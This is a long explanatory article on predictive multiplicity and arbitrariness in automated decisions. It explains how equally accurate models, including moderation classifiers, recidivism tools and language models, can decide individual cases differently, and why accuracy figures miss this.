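# Arbitrariness and Error in Automated Decisions: What Accuracy Figures Miss About Procedural and Expressive Rights

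## What separates an arbitrary decision from a wrong one?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that settle questions about people that officials, managers or moderators used to settle, such as who gets a loan, which defendant is likely to reoffend and which online posts stay up. Many of them rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its decision rule from past examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Developers usually judge such a system by its accuracy, the share of decisions in a test set that match the correct answers. A growing literature in computer science, philosophy and law deals with a fault that this figure can miss. A highly accurate system may decide a particular case one way for no reason anyone could give, because the outcome depends on an accident of how the developers built it. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025),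 a survey of research on how equally good models come to differ, found 80 papers that focus on that subject.

Suppose a social media platform removes a user's post as toxic. The user can object that the rule did not forbid the post, perhaps because it quoted an insult to criticise it. This is a complaint about error, meaning that the decision does not match the correct answer. The user can also object that another run of the same system would have kept the post. That is a complaint about arbitrariness, meaning that the decision depended on something that gives no reason for it. The user can make this second complaint without claiming that the post followed the rule.

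In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) describe a decision that is both arbitrary and wrong. A model trained with random seed 1 restricts a piece of protected journalism that the same model, trained with random seed 42, would have left alone. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values and the order in which it receives the data, and it is chosen without regard to the article's content.

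### What an accuracy figure counts

The system that removed the post is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, here "toxic" and "not toxic". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit examples that people have labelled. The model then typically computes a score between 0 and 1 for each new post, and the platform removes any post whose score reaches a chosen threshold. A harmless post that it removes is a false positive, and a toxic post that it leaves up is a false negative. These terms depend on convention. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that "positive" can mean either a yes decision or the presence of some condition, so a wrongly refused loan is a false negative if the model approves applicants and a false positive if it predicts default.

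A platform can give reasons for its threshold. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a standard formula that divides the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. If the platform thinks a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a wrongful failure to remove, the threshold should be 3/(3+1), or 0.75. If a removed post scored 0.76 but would have scored 0.74 with another random seed, its removal depended on the choice of seed, for which the platform can give no reason.

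Suppose the classifier is tested on 1,000 labelled posts, 200 of which are toxic, and removes 190, of which 160 are toxic. It has made 30 false positives and 40 false negatives, so its accuracy is 930 out of 1,000, or 93%. This figure compares one model's answers with the labels and doesn't measure whether another run would give the same answers. A post that the model got right but would have got wrong under another seed counts as much toward the 93% as a post that every run would get right.

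Arbitrary decisions need not be rare, because models with about the same accuracy can give conflicting predictions for the same case, which is known as predictive multiplicity. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, gives an example from COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records widely used in research on predicting reoffending. Cooper trained 100 models of one type, each with its own seed and its own random resample of the records, and compared their predictions for two people in the test data. All 100 models made the same prediction about one person. For the other, 50 predicted a new offence and 50 did not. Agencies deploy just one model, and nobody could tell from its output alone which of these two predictions the other models disagreed on.

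### Right by luck, wrong by rule

Cooper, Lee and colleagues define self-consistency as the probability that two models drawn from the same training process agree on a given case. The measure doesn't use the recorded outcome, so neither an even split among the models nor unanimity shows what the person went on to do. They point out that a process can be perfectly self-consistent and still inaccurate. A decision can therefore be arbitrary, wrong, both or neither.

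| | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | A post threatens a named person with violence. The policy forbids threats, and every training run removes it. | A news report quotes a slur, which the policy allows. Half of the training runs would remove the report, but the one in use happens to keep it. |
| **Wrong** | A lender refuses everyone in a postcode where 80% of residents pay their bills late, including the 20% who pay on time. | The same news report comes down, because the run in use started from a different seed. |

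The two cells on the right show the same report with two different outcomes, decided by chance. When the report survives, the decision counts as correct in the test, and the report's author never learns how easily it could have gone the other way. Whether that author has grounds for complaint is a hard question, and accuracy figures don't help answer it.

The postcode rule comes from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which uses it as a simplified illustration of how group predictions fail individuals. The rule is consistently wrong about people in the area who pay on time. The lender has a reason for it, since most people there do pay late, and retraining on the same information would probably produce the same refusals. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), describes a real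 case of consistent error. Software that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. Changing the random seed would not have helped, because the software had no place to record the relevant fact.

The difference between the columns is a matter of degree. The outcome of a case depends less on chance when 95 runs in 100 agree than when 50 do, and any cutoff between them needs its own justification.

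Calling a decision wrong requires a correct answer to compare it with. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* treats the right decision from a social perspective as the ideal standard, and accepts that evaluators have to approximate it. Tests of toxicity classifiers use the labels human annotators chose as the approximation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of incorrect decision. Roughly, a decision is normatively incorrect when it departs from what the decision maker's own norms call for in that person's case, and epistemically incorrect when it departs from what those norms call for given accurate data of the kind the system uses. A loan refusal based on a mistyped income can be epistemically incorrect. An applicant who would have repaid, but whose accurate file looks just like the files of people who default,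 can only complain that the refusal was normatively incorrect.

Sometimes there is no correct answer to check a decision against. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) makes this point about credit scores. Whether a borrower repays is a fact, but nobody has a true credit score to compare with the predicted one. A borrower therefore cannot easily call the score an error, but can still complain that another run would have produced a higher one.

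### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

People often mean different things when they call an algorithm arbitrary. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman began an influential 2022 article by sorting these meanings, which Cooper, Frankle and De Sa summarise as unpredictable, unconstrained and unreasonable. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take a simpler division from the same article, between decisions that are inconsistent and decisions that lack a reasoned basis. Lacking a reasoned basis is much the same as being unreasonable, so there are four meanings to distinguish.

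A decision may be called arbitrary because it was unpredictable, meaning that the person affected could not have seen it coming. People plan around the rules they know, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan regard the loss of that ability as a threat to autonomy. But unpredictability alone is a weak objection, since a housing lottery is unpredictable by design. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, therefore reserve "arbitrary" for selection that nobody considered, and "random" for selection that someone purposely left to chance. An authority with too few homes for equally needy applicants can explain why it drew lots, but a developer who never thought about the random seed cannot explain why it was allowed to affect the decision.

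A decision can be arbitrary because it is *unconstrained by rules*, meaning that the decider acts on whim. Whether software can make such a decision depends on what counts as a rule. A trained model is a fixed mathematical procedure, and in that sense it is strictly rule-bound. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa doubt that this is what lawyers mean by the term. Gomez and colleagues go further and argue that moderation that varies with the seed departs from the rules that should govern it, namely the law and the platform's own policy. Both sides can be right about their own sense of "rule", so they can't resolve the disagreement until they say which sense they mean.

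A decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent across like cases. Two people who are the same in every respect relevant to the rule get different answers, perhaps because they applied in different weeks or drew different caseworkers. Automation has an advantage here because, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say, it forces an institution to fix its scheme in advance and then applies that scheme the same way every time.

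That advantage is smaller for systems that read free text. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite complaints that American consumers had filed about financial companies. The models were told to preserve every fact while rewriting each complaint in 36 styles, which suggested writers of different age, education, social status and place. Three fixed systems then chose a remedy for each version. Depending on the system, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Two outside language models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, but the instability persisted among the rewrites that neither flagged. So a deployed system may always give the same output for the same input and still decide the same case differently when it is worded differently.

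A decision can be arbitrary because its basis does nothing to justify it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach applies this test consistently, it is arbitrary because sneaker colour has no bearing on who will win the race.

A deployed algorithm can be in the coach's position without relying on anything so silly. Once deployed, the platform's seed-1 model will treat every identical copy of the post alike for as long as it runs. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa trace the chance to training, where a nondeterministic procedure produces a deterministic model. The platform has a good reason to use a classifier with 93% accuracy, but it has no reason to choose this one over an equally accurate one that would have kept the post, unless it compared the two on some other ground.

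Developers have reasons for many of their choices. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi distinguish intentional choices, which developers make knowing their effects, from conventional ones, which they make out of habit or convenience, and arbitrary ones, whose effects they can discover only after training. Their standard example of an arbitrary choice is the random seed. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) argues that the effect of such a choice can be severe for an individual even when it seems inconsequential in expectation.

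A defender of the platform can argue that a reason for using the system also justifies each decision it makes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a growing body of opinion that this argument fails, because a decision is hard to justify on its substance when it depends on which of several equally defensible models someone deployed. The paper also cautions that an arbitrary model need not make the decision arbitrary when a person makes the final call, and there is little evidence on how often it does.

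### The rights at stake

Procedural rights concern how someone makes a decision. They include notice, reasons, an impartial decider, consistent rules and a chance to contest the result. Meyer et al. (2024) likewise distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns how someone decides regardless of the outcome, from the fairness of outcomes. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 state parties, contains a strong version of these rights, entitling everyone to a fair and public hearing by a competent, independent and impartial tribunal.

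Expressive rights are rights to hold opinions, to speak and publish, and to seek and receive information. Article 19 of the same treaty protects them and allows only restrictions that the law provides for and that are necessary for certain aims, such as protecting other people's reputations or public order. Removing the post affects the rights of its author, who wanted to publish it, and of other people who might have wanted to read it.

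Gomez and colleagues read the two articles together and conclude that anyone who restricts speech must do so impartially and under rules. Applying this to private platforms takes some interpretation, because Article 14 is about courts and the treaty binds states. The researchers acknowledge that the treaty places no direct obligations on companies, and rely on legislation such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, along with international business standards, to extend its principles to them.

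Expressive harm, the message of disrespect that a decision may send to the person who receives it, is different from interference with expressive rights. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan do not use the term, but they come close to the idea when they write that arbitrary decision making "shows a lack of respect for the people subject to them". A bank that decided loan applications by tossing a coin would not stop anyone from speaking, but its applicants might fairly conclude that it did not think they were worth giving a reason to. The person whose post was removed has lost an opportunity to speak, whether or not the removal felt like an insult.

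The disputed claim is that chance in an automated decision can violate procedural and expressive rights even when the system's average accuracy is high. Creel and Hellman reject this claim for isolated decisions.

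## How can equally accurate models decide the same case differently?

Accuracy measures how many cases a model gets wrong, but not which ones. Suppose a platform trains ten models to sort 1,000 posts into toxic and not toxic, and each model gets 100 posts wrong. Every model is then 90% accurate. If they all misjudge the same 100 posts, they agree on every post. If each misjudges a different 100, with no overlap, then for every post, nine models are right and one is wrong.

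### From rival explanations to rival decisions

The statistician Breiman (2001) called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about an incident but tell very different stories. In one of Breiman's examples, an analyst looks for the five variables out of 30 that best predict an outcome. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many may come within 1% of the lowest error, each with different variables as the important ones. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting values and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

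Breiman was arguing against colleagues who read a fitted equation as a description of how nature had produced the data. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many models are equally good, such a modeller cannot tell which of them generated the data. This is a problem about explanation, and it need not affect how anyone is treated, since two models can rely on different variables and still decide every case alike.

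*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example of equally accurate models that decide cases differently. It has 100 data points in four groups of 25, one for each combination of two yes-or-no features. The correct label is positive when exactly one of the features is present. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight line between the positives and the negatives, can get at most three of the four groups right, and its accuracy is the same whichever group it gets wrong. Four classifiers therefore tie at 75%, each wrong about a different 25 points. Gathering more data of the same kind would not break the tie.

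### Which models count as equally accurate

Researchers call the set of competing models the Rashomon set. To define it, they fix a class of models H, a reference model h₀ (usually the best one found, or the one in use) and a small margin ε. Writing err(h) for the share of cases that model h gets wrong, the set is

R(ε) = { h in H : err(h) ≤ err(h₀) + ε }.

The set of competing models contains every model of the chosen kind whose error rate exceeds the reference model's by no more than ε. Marx and colleagues measure error on the training data, while *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) uses accuracy on test data. Gomez and colleagues instead admit models with at most (1 + ε) times the reference model's training error, so the same ε can set different limits in different studies. If the reference model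 is wrong on 10% of cases and ε is 0.016, the additive rule allows up to 11.6% error and the multiplicative rule allows up to 10.16%.

No standard method exists for choosing the margin ε. A margin that is too narrow excludes models that scored lower only by chance. On 1,000 test posts, a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so a developer has little reason to prefer a model that scored 90.5% to one that scored 90%. Marx and colleagues therefore recommend a margin wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model would do best in deployment. But if the margin is too wide, the set includes models that are clearly less accurate. Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed ten percentage points in an experiment whose best model was 77.6% accurate, so a model with 67.6% accuracy could qualify. A person refused by the best model has a weak complaint if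 only a model that much less accurate would have accepted them.

For most kinds of model, nobody can list the whole Rashomon set. Researchers instead retrain many times, varying something on each run, and keep the models that fall within the margin. So the measures below usually describe a sample of the set.

### Four measures of disagreement

The arbitrariness rate is the share of cases on which at least two of the sampled models disagree. It is 0% when the ten models misjudge the same posts and 100% when they misjudge different ones. Gomez and colleagues adapted it from a measure that Marx and colleagues call ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least one competing model disagrees with the reference model. The two measures are equal when there are only two possible labels and the sample includes the reference model, because if any two models disagree, one of them must disagree with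 the reference model.

Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that disagree on a case. Suppose that B₀ of B models predict "not toxic" and B₁ predict "toxic". There are B(B−1) ways to pick one model and then another. In B₀·B₁ of them the first pick predicts "not toxic" and the second "toxic", and in the same number the order is reversed. Pairwise disagreement is therefore

2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B−1)).

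For a post that nine models judge one way and one model the other, this is 2·9·1 / (10·9), or 20%.

Cooper and colleagues estimate self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree, as

1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B−1)),

which comes to 0.8 for the same post. On a given collection of models it is simply one minus pairwise disagreement, but Cooper and colleagues count every model the training process produces, while Gomez and colleagues first discard those outside the Rashomon set. An even split gives the lowest possible value. With ten models that is 0.44, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of models grows. The person in the COMPAS records about whom Cooper's 100 models divided 50 to 50 has a self-consistency of 0.495.

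Frohnapfel and colleagues propose the conflict ratio, the share of models on the minority side (min(B₀, B₁) / B). The post with one dissenting model has a conflict ratio of 0.1.

These measures can rank the same systems differently. Suppose that in a third arrangement of the ten models, five misjudge posts 1 to 100 and the other five misjudge posts 101 to 200.

| | All ten err on the same 100 posts | Two camps of five, each with its own 100 | Each errs on a different 100 |
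|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of every model** | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Arbitrariness rate** | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| **Pairwise disagreement, averaged over all posts** | 0% | 11% | 20% |
| **Self-consistency of a contested post** | no contested posts | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| **Conflict ratio of a contested post** | no contested posts | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The arbitrariness rate is five times as high in the last arrangement as in the two camps. But the models split evenly on the contested posts in the two camps, while in the last arrangement only one model in ten disagrees with the rest on each post. Frohnapfel and colleagues offer δ-ambiguity for people who care mainly about close splits. It is the share of cases whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ. When δ is 0.2, the δ-ambiguity is 20% for the two camps and zero for the last arrangement, which reverses the ranking.

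All of this assumes a yes-or-no output. Some systems only produce a score, such as a percentage risk of default, and two models will almost never give exactly the same score. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts a case as contested when a competing model would change the risk estimate by at least a stated amount.

### What accuracy can guarantee

High accuracy does put a ceiling on how much two models can disagree. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. So every disagreement contains an error. If the models have error rates e₁ and e₂, and b is the share of cases that both get wrong, the share of cases on which they disagree is

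e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and both err on a share b of cases, the first errs alone on e₁ − b of cases and the second errs alone on e₂ − b. They disagree only on these cases. Since b cannot be negative, two models that each have error rate e can disagree on at most 2e of cases. Marx and colleagues reach nearly the same result by treating the labels and the two sets of predictions as three points and using the fact that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. Their limit is 2·err(h₀) + ε, because they allow a competing model's error rate to exceed that of the reference model h₀ by up to ε.

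Two models with 90% accuracy can therefore disagree on at most 200 of the 1,000 posts. They disagree on 200 when they misjudge entirely different posts (b = 0), and on none when they misjudge the same ones (b = 10%). A developer can calculate the error rates e₁ and e₂ from the accuracy figures, but has to compare the models case by case to learn b, the share of posts that both misjudge.

The ceiling also applies only to pairs of models. In a larger collection, the share of cases on which models disagree can be as high as the sum of all their error rates. Ten models with 90% accuracy can therefore disagree on every post, and so can 100 models with 99% accuracy.

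If the "correct" labels are annotators' opinions, the arithmetic still holds, but a disagreement between two models shows only that one of them differs from the annotators. Where there is no true value, as with a credit score, there are no errors to count, so the ceiling on disagreement no longer applies.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) studies systems that pass doubtful cases to a human expert. Errors that all the models share are a problem for these systems. If the ten models make the same 100 errors, a system that refers only the posts they disagree on would refer none, and all 100 errors would go through.

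### Why the arbitrariness rate depends on how many models one trains

Adding models can raise the arbitrariness rate or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, because once two models conflict over a post, no further model can undo the conflict. When each of the ten models errs on a different 100 posts, the rate is 20% with two models, 30% with three, and 100% with all ten, while average pairwise disagreement stays at 20%. The survey of this literature by Ganesh and colleagues lists ambiguity among the measures that adding models never lowers, and self-consistency among those that it can raise or lower.

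An arbitrariness rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many models they trained and what they varied. It also usually underestimates the rate for the full set of similarly accurate models. On one version of the COMPAS records, Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 linear models with different settings and found that 10% of people received conflicting predictions. They then used an optimiser to search all linear models for the most accurate one that contradicted the reference model about each person. If that model's error rate was within one percentage point of the best, they counted the person as having conflicting predictions. The share rose to 44%.

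That search shows the worst case, since one obscure model among millions is enough to make a person's prediction contested. Pairwise disagreement and the conflict ratio better indicate how likely a different outcome was, but only if the sampled models resemble those the developer might have deployed.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have long divided prediction error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error no model could remove, because the available information doesn't determine the outcome. Bias is the error that arises because a method's typical prediction across training samples is wrong. Variance is the error that arises because predictions change with the training sample.

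If the ten models came from ten training samples, the two original arrangements would be the two extremes for variance. If all ten misjudge the same 100 posts, the error is bias or label noise, with no variance. If each misjudges a different 100, the majority is right about every post and the whole 10% error is variance. Consistent error, as in the postcode example, counts as bias, and arbitrariness is much closer to variance.

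Cooper and colleagues derived self-consistency from variance. Their variance formula includes the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and when both costs equal 1 it reduces to pairwise disagreement. They dropped the costs because doubling both would inflate the variance without changing any decision.

As Ganesh and colleagues explain in their survey, variance in the textbook sense concerns how sensitive one method is to its training data, whereas predictive multiplicity also covers models that differ in their seed, settings or design. But multiplicity counts only models good enough to deploy, while standard measures of a model's uncertainty also include poor ones. The narrower set is more useful to a person who wants to know whether a decision could easily have gone the other way, because a developer would have discarded the poor models.

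### Where chance enters training

A neural network's training starts from some set of internal numbers and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the examples. It can settle on many different sets of numbers with about the same error. Which one it reaches depends on the starting numbers and the order of the examples, and the random seed fixes both. Changing the seed can therefore shift a case's score while leaving the overall error about the same. Cases near the threshold are the most exposed, since a small shift is enough to change the outcome. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) likewise describes the variation in predictions as especially pronounced near decision boundaries.

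Equally accurate models can also differ because they were trained on slightly different samples. A lender has records of the customers who happened to apply in certain years, but a slightly different set would have been just as suitable for training. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the data, the resulting decision tree could look quite different yet have almost the same test error.

Frohnapfel and colleagues show that researchers can miss much of the disagreement between models if they vary the training settings but not the data. They generated artificial data in which half the cases had identical features and labels assigned by coin toss, so good models should split evenly over them. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, changing only the seed and other settings. The trees largely agreed even on the coin-toss cases, because they had all learned the same chance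 patterns in the sample. A set of 200 trees, each trained on its own random resample of 800 examples, came much closer to the true amount of disagreement. Studies that vary only the seed may therefore understate how much a decision depends on chance.

Equally accurate models can also disagree because of design choices, such as which features to include, which type of model to use and how to handle missing data. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) studied the handling of missing data with a dataset for predicting income. The share of people with contested predictions ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on how the researchers filled in the missing values. A developer may have good reasons for such a choice, and to that extent its effects are not arbitrary. But many developers start from data that somebody else has already cleaned.

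The same paper warns against reading a low arbitrariness rate as good news, because the rate can fall simply when the data become harder to fit. Although noisier tasks generally show more multiplicity than cleaner ones, a harder dataset can show less if developers keep the same standard for a good model and change only the data. Fewer models then meet the standard, and a smaller set cannot have a higher arbitrariness rate. Ganesh and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the set is smaller for the harder of two datasets that differ in a single record, and their experiments suggest the same for larger changes.

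Chance also affects decisions whenever a developer replaces the model. In the case where each model errs on different posts, swapping one for the other changes the decision on 200 posts while accuracy stays at exactly 90%. Marx and colleagues use the term "discrepancy" for the largest such change within the Rashomon set. These changes can harm people who acted on an earlier decision. A lender might tell a refused applicant that a certain amount of savings would have secured the loan, but Ganesh and colleagues note in their survey that such advice can become invalid once the lender updates the model.

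### Prompts and repeated runs

Language models add two more sources of variation in decisions. Organisations often use them without retraining, by writing a prompt that describes the task, so the wording of the prompt partly determines how the model decides cases, as training does for a classifier.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, apply measures of predictive multiplicity to prompts. They gave 16 language models multiple-choice questions and varied the form of the prompt, for instance by shuffling the answer options. On the Med-HALT medical questions, accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, yet several models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. These were fairly small, older models with accuracy below 30% on this test, and at error rates above 70% the 2e limit does not restrict disagreement. The result is therefore a poor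 guide to how today's best models behave, but it shows that accuracy can stay nearly constant while many individual answers change.

The researchers also separate two kinds of mistake that a single test would treat alike. Two versions of the model Llama 3 gave the same wrong answer to a question about treating a pregnant woman. When the researchers shuffled the options, one version kept changing its answer, which showed that its mistake was a matter of chance. The other made a consistent error and kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. The researchers count an answer as stable if its self-consistency across prompts is at least 0.8. Posts on which nine models in ten agree would just meet that threshold.

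The second source is variation between runs of the same prompt. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) repeated each classification three times at a moderate temperature. Stronger models varied less between runs, and for models larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, agreement was typically above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

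Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can remain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences hardly moved probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly moved those between 0.2 and 0.8. So here, too, chance has the most effect when no option is clearly the most probable.

A stable success rate can also hide variation in individual cases. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the requirements. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues, however, that an organisation needn't make every run identical as long as the variation doesn't affect the properties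 its process depends on. For example, two differently worded assessments of a loan application are harmless if both lead to the same decision.

A language model can give consistent results each time a prompt is repeated and still give different results when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had language models pick 20 genes from the same list under two prompts with nearly the same meaning. For some models, the two selections barely overlapped, even when each prompt gave highly stable results from run to run.

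### Chance before deployment and chance at each decision

Chance affects an ordinary classifier only before deployment, and the trained model then applies one fixed rule to every case. *Data as a Lever* borrows the phrase "arbitrarily consistent" for this kind of consistency, which rests on an arbitrary choice. An organisation's instructions to a language model work similarly, because the organisation settles them once and applies them to everybody. With run-to-run variation, by contrast, chance affects each decision separately.

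If the platform deploys one of the ten models that misjudge different posts, the same 100 authors will lose each time they resubmit, and an appeal that reruns the model will give the same result. Only a comparison with another model would reveal that these decisions depended on which of the ten the platform chose.

Suppose the platform instead picks one of the ten at random for each decision. Expected accuracy is still 90%, but every author now faces a one-in-ten chance of a wrong decision, and two identical copies of a post will receive different decisions 18% of the time. Authors can discover this by submitting the same post twice. An author who gets a wrong decision will probably get the right one by resubmitting the post.

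## How many decisions depend on chance?

Splits as even as the one Cooper and colleagues found for a person in the COMPAS records are common in that dataset. They trained 101 random forests on COMPAS, each on its own random resample of the training records. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on each case. They then compared the forests' predictions for people left out of the training data, and repeated this with ten different divisions of the records into training and test data.

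For about half of the people, self-consistency was below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests predicted differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so the forests split almost evenly. If an agency used one of these forests, its predictions for that quarter would depend on which one it happened to use. The forests were poor predictors, with an average error rate of 36.6%, and the researchers didn't discard the less accurate ones.

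The share can be much lower on other data. On Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the same kind of forest was wrong about 17.3% of people, and most people had a self-consistency above 0.9. Predictions for men were less consistent than those for women and more often wrong (21.2%, against 9.0% for women). On COMPAS, white and non-white defendants had nearly identical self-consistency.

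### A prison system where the models mostly agree

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found far less disagreement in a system that is in use. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool named RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend, and judges consider assessments based on it when deciding on parole. The researchers assembled records of about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019 and identified who had returned to prison for a new crime within five years.

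RisCanvi's record shows how little accuracy alone can reveal. It was right about 71.5% of the people released in 2019, but it predicted that almost everyone would stay out of prison, and it missed 84% of those who reoffended. Singh and Castillo instead trained simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for an inmate's characteristics. These were right about only 64.6% of people but missed just 17% of reoffenders. They then searched for alternatives that came within one percentage point of the best error rate they had found on the training data and made errors at similar rates across groups by age, sex and nationality.

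The search produced 78 models. For the 1,881 people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people. The points the models gave for the same characteristic varied widely, so they were not near copies.

To judge how high 91% is, Singh and Castillo calculated the lowest average agreement that a set of models could have, given its average error rate. If r of K models misjudge a person, each of them disagrees with each of the K − r models that are right, so r(K − r) pairs disagree. Each additional wrong model adds fewer disagreeing pairs than the one before, and once half the models are wrong, further errors reduce the disagreement. For a given total number of errors, disagreement is therefore greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people.

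If L is the models' average error rate, an even spread means that μ = K·L models are wrong about each person. This is seldom a whole number, so δ stands for its fractional part. The paper's Proposition 1 is then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

The divisor is the number of pairs of models, and the δ term is needed because only a whole number of models can be wrong about any one person. For ten models with 90% accuracy, μ is 1 and δ is 0, so the limit is 1 − 9/45, or 0.8. The ten moderation models that each misjudge a different 100 posts have exactly this self-consistency, so they are the worst case.

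Seventy-eight models with the 35% error rate of the initial scoring systems could agree as little as 54% of the time. The Catalan models agreed much more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo suggest settling disputed cases in the inmate's favour by giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. Compared with the initial scoring systems, this lowered the share of non-reoffenders labelled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%. But it also raised the share of reoffenders who were missed from 17% to 31%, which makes the public less safe.

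The COMPAS forests had almost the same error rate as the Catalan scoring systems, so accuracy cannot explain why the forests were so much less consistent. Singh and Castillo think their extra requirements may have made the Catalan systems more consistent. Every model had to make similar errors across groups, and its risk score could not fall when an inmate's circumstances got worse. Fewer models meet such requirements, and those that do may make more similar predictions. The studies also trained their models differently. Cooper and colleagues resampled the training records for every model, whereas all 78 Catalan models learned from the same records.

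### Changing the training data

Frohnapfel and colleagues found in their experiment with coin-toss labels that training every model on the same records can hide disagreement. They tested whether this also happens with real data, using the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. They trained 253 decision trees in each of six ways to predict from 13 characteristics whether a person had a job. All six used the same range of seeds and settings, and the researchers kept the trees whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best.

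In the simplest version, every tree learned from the same 7,000 people. This version had the fewest people with conflicting predictions and the fewest on whom the trees were close to evenly split. At the other extreme, every tree learned from 7,000 new people, which was possible only because the survey covers about 1.7 million. Giving each tree a random resample of the original 7,000 produced a similar amount of conflict to using new people, as did adding a little random noise to the records, and neither required new data. Leaving out one of the 13 characteristics for each tree worked less well.

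Resampling can also overestimate how many decisions depend on chance. Trees trained on resamples of only 2,800 or 4,200 records produced more near-even splits than trees trained on 7,000 new people, probably because trees vary more when they have less data. The estimate therefore also depends on the size of the resamples, and no size is neutral. Still, the experiment suggests that the Catalan models would have agreed less than 91% of the time if each had learned from a slightly different set of past releases.

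A few hundred models seem to be enough to find most of the decisions that depend on the choice of model, if researchers vary both the data and the settings. On a simplified version of COMPAS, Frohnapfel and colleagues used an algorithm that lists every small decision tree within the accuracy margin. It found more than two million, and for 52% of the people, at least two of them disagreed. In a sample of 500 trees trained in the ordinary way, the figure was 48%.

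### Fairness methods can add disagreement

Fairness requirements may narrow the choice of models, as Singh and Castillo suggest, but they can also widen it. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, give a simple example in which a classifier accepts everyone above some cutoff on a single scale. A cutoff of zero makes the fewest errors, but it produces a gap of 0.15 between two groups, and a fairness rule allows at most 0.1. Once the rule excludes zero, two other cutoffs tie for the fewest errors. People who fall between them are accepted under one and refused under the other, and neither accuracy nor the fairness rule gives the developer a reason to prefer either cutoff.

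The researchers then tested methods that developers use to equalise outcomes between groups. They trained ten versions of each model on the same data, changing only the random seed, and applied the methods to each version. One dataset came from ENEM, a Brazilian college entrance exam, and the models predicted whether a student would score highly in the humanities. The researchers measured unfairness as the average of two differences between racial groups, one in the true positive rate (the share of actual high scorers that a model identifies) and the other in the false positive rate.

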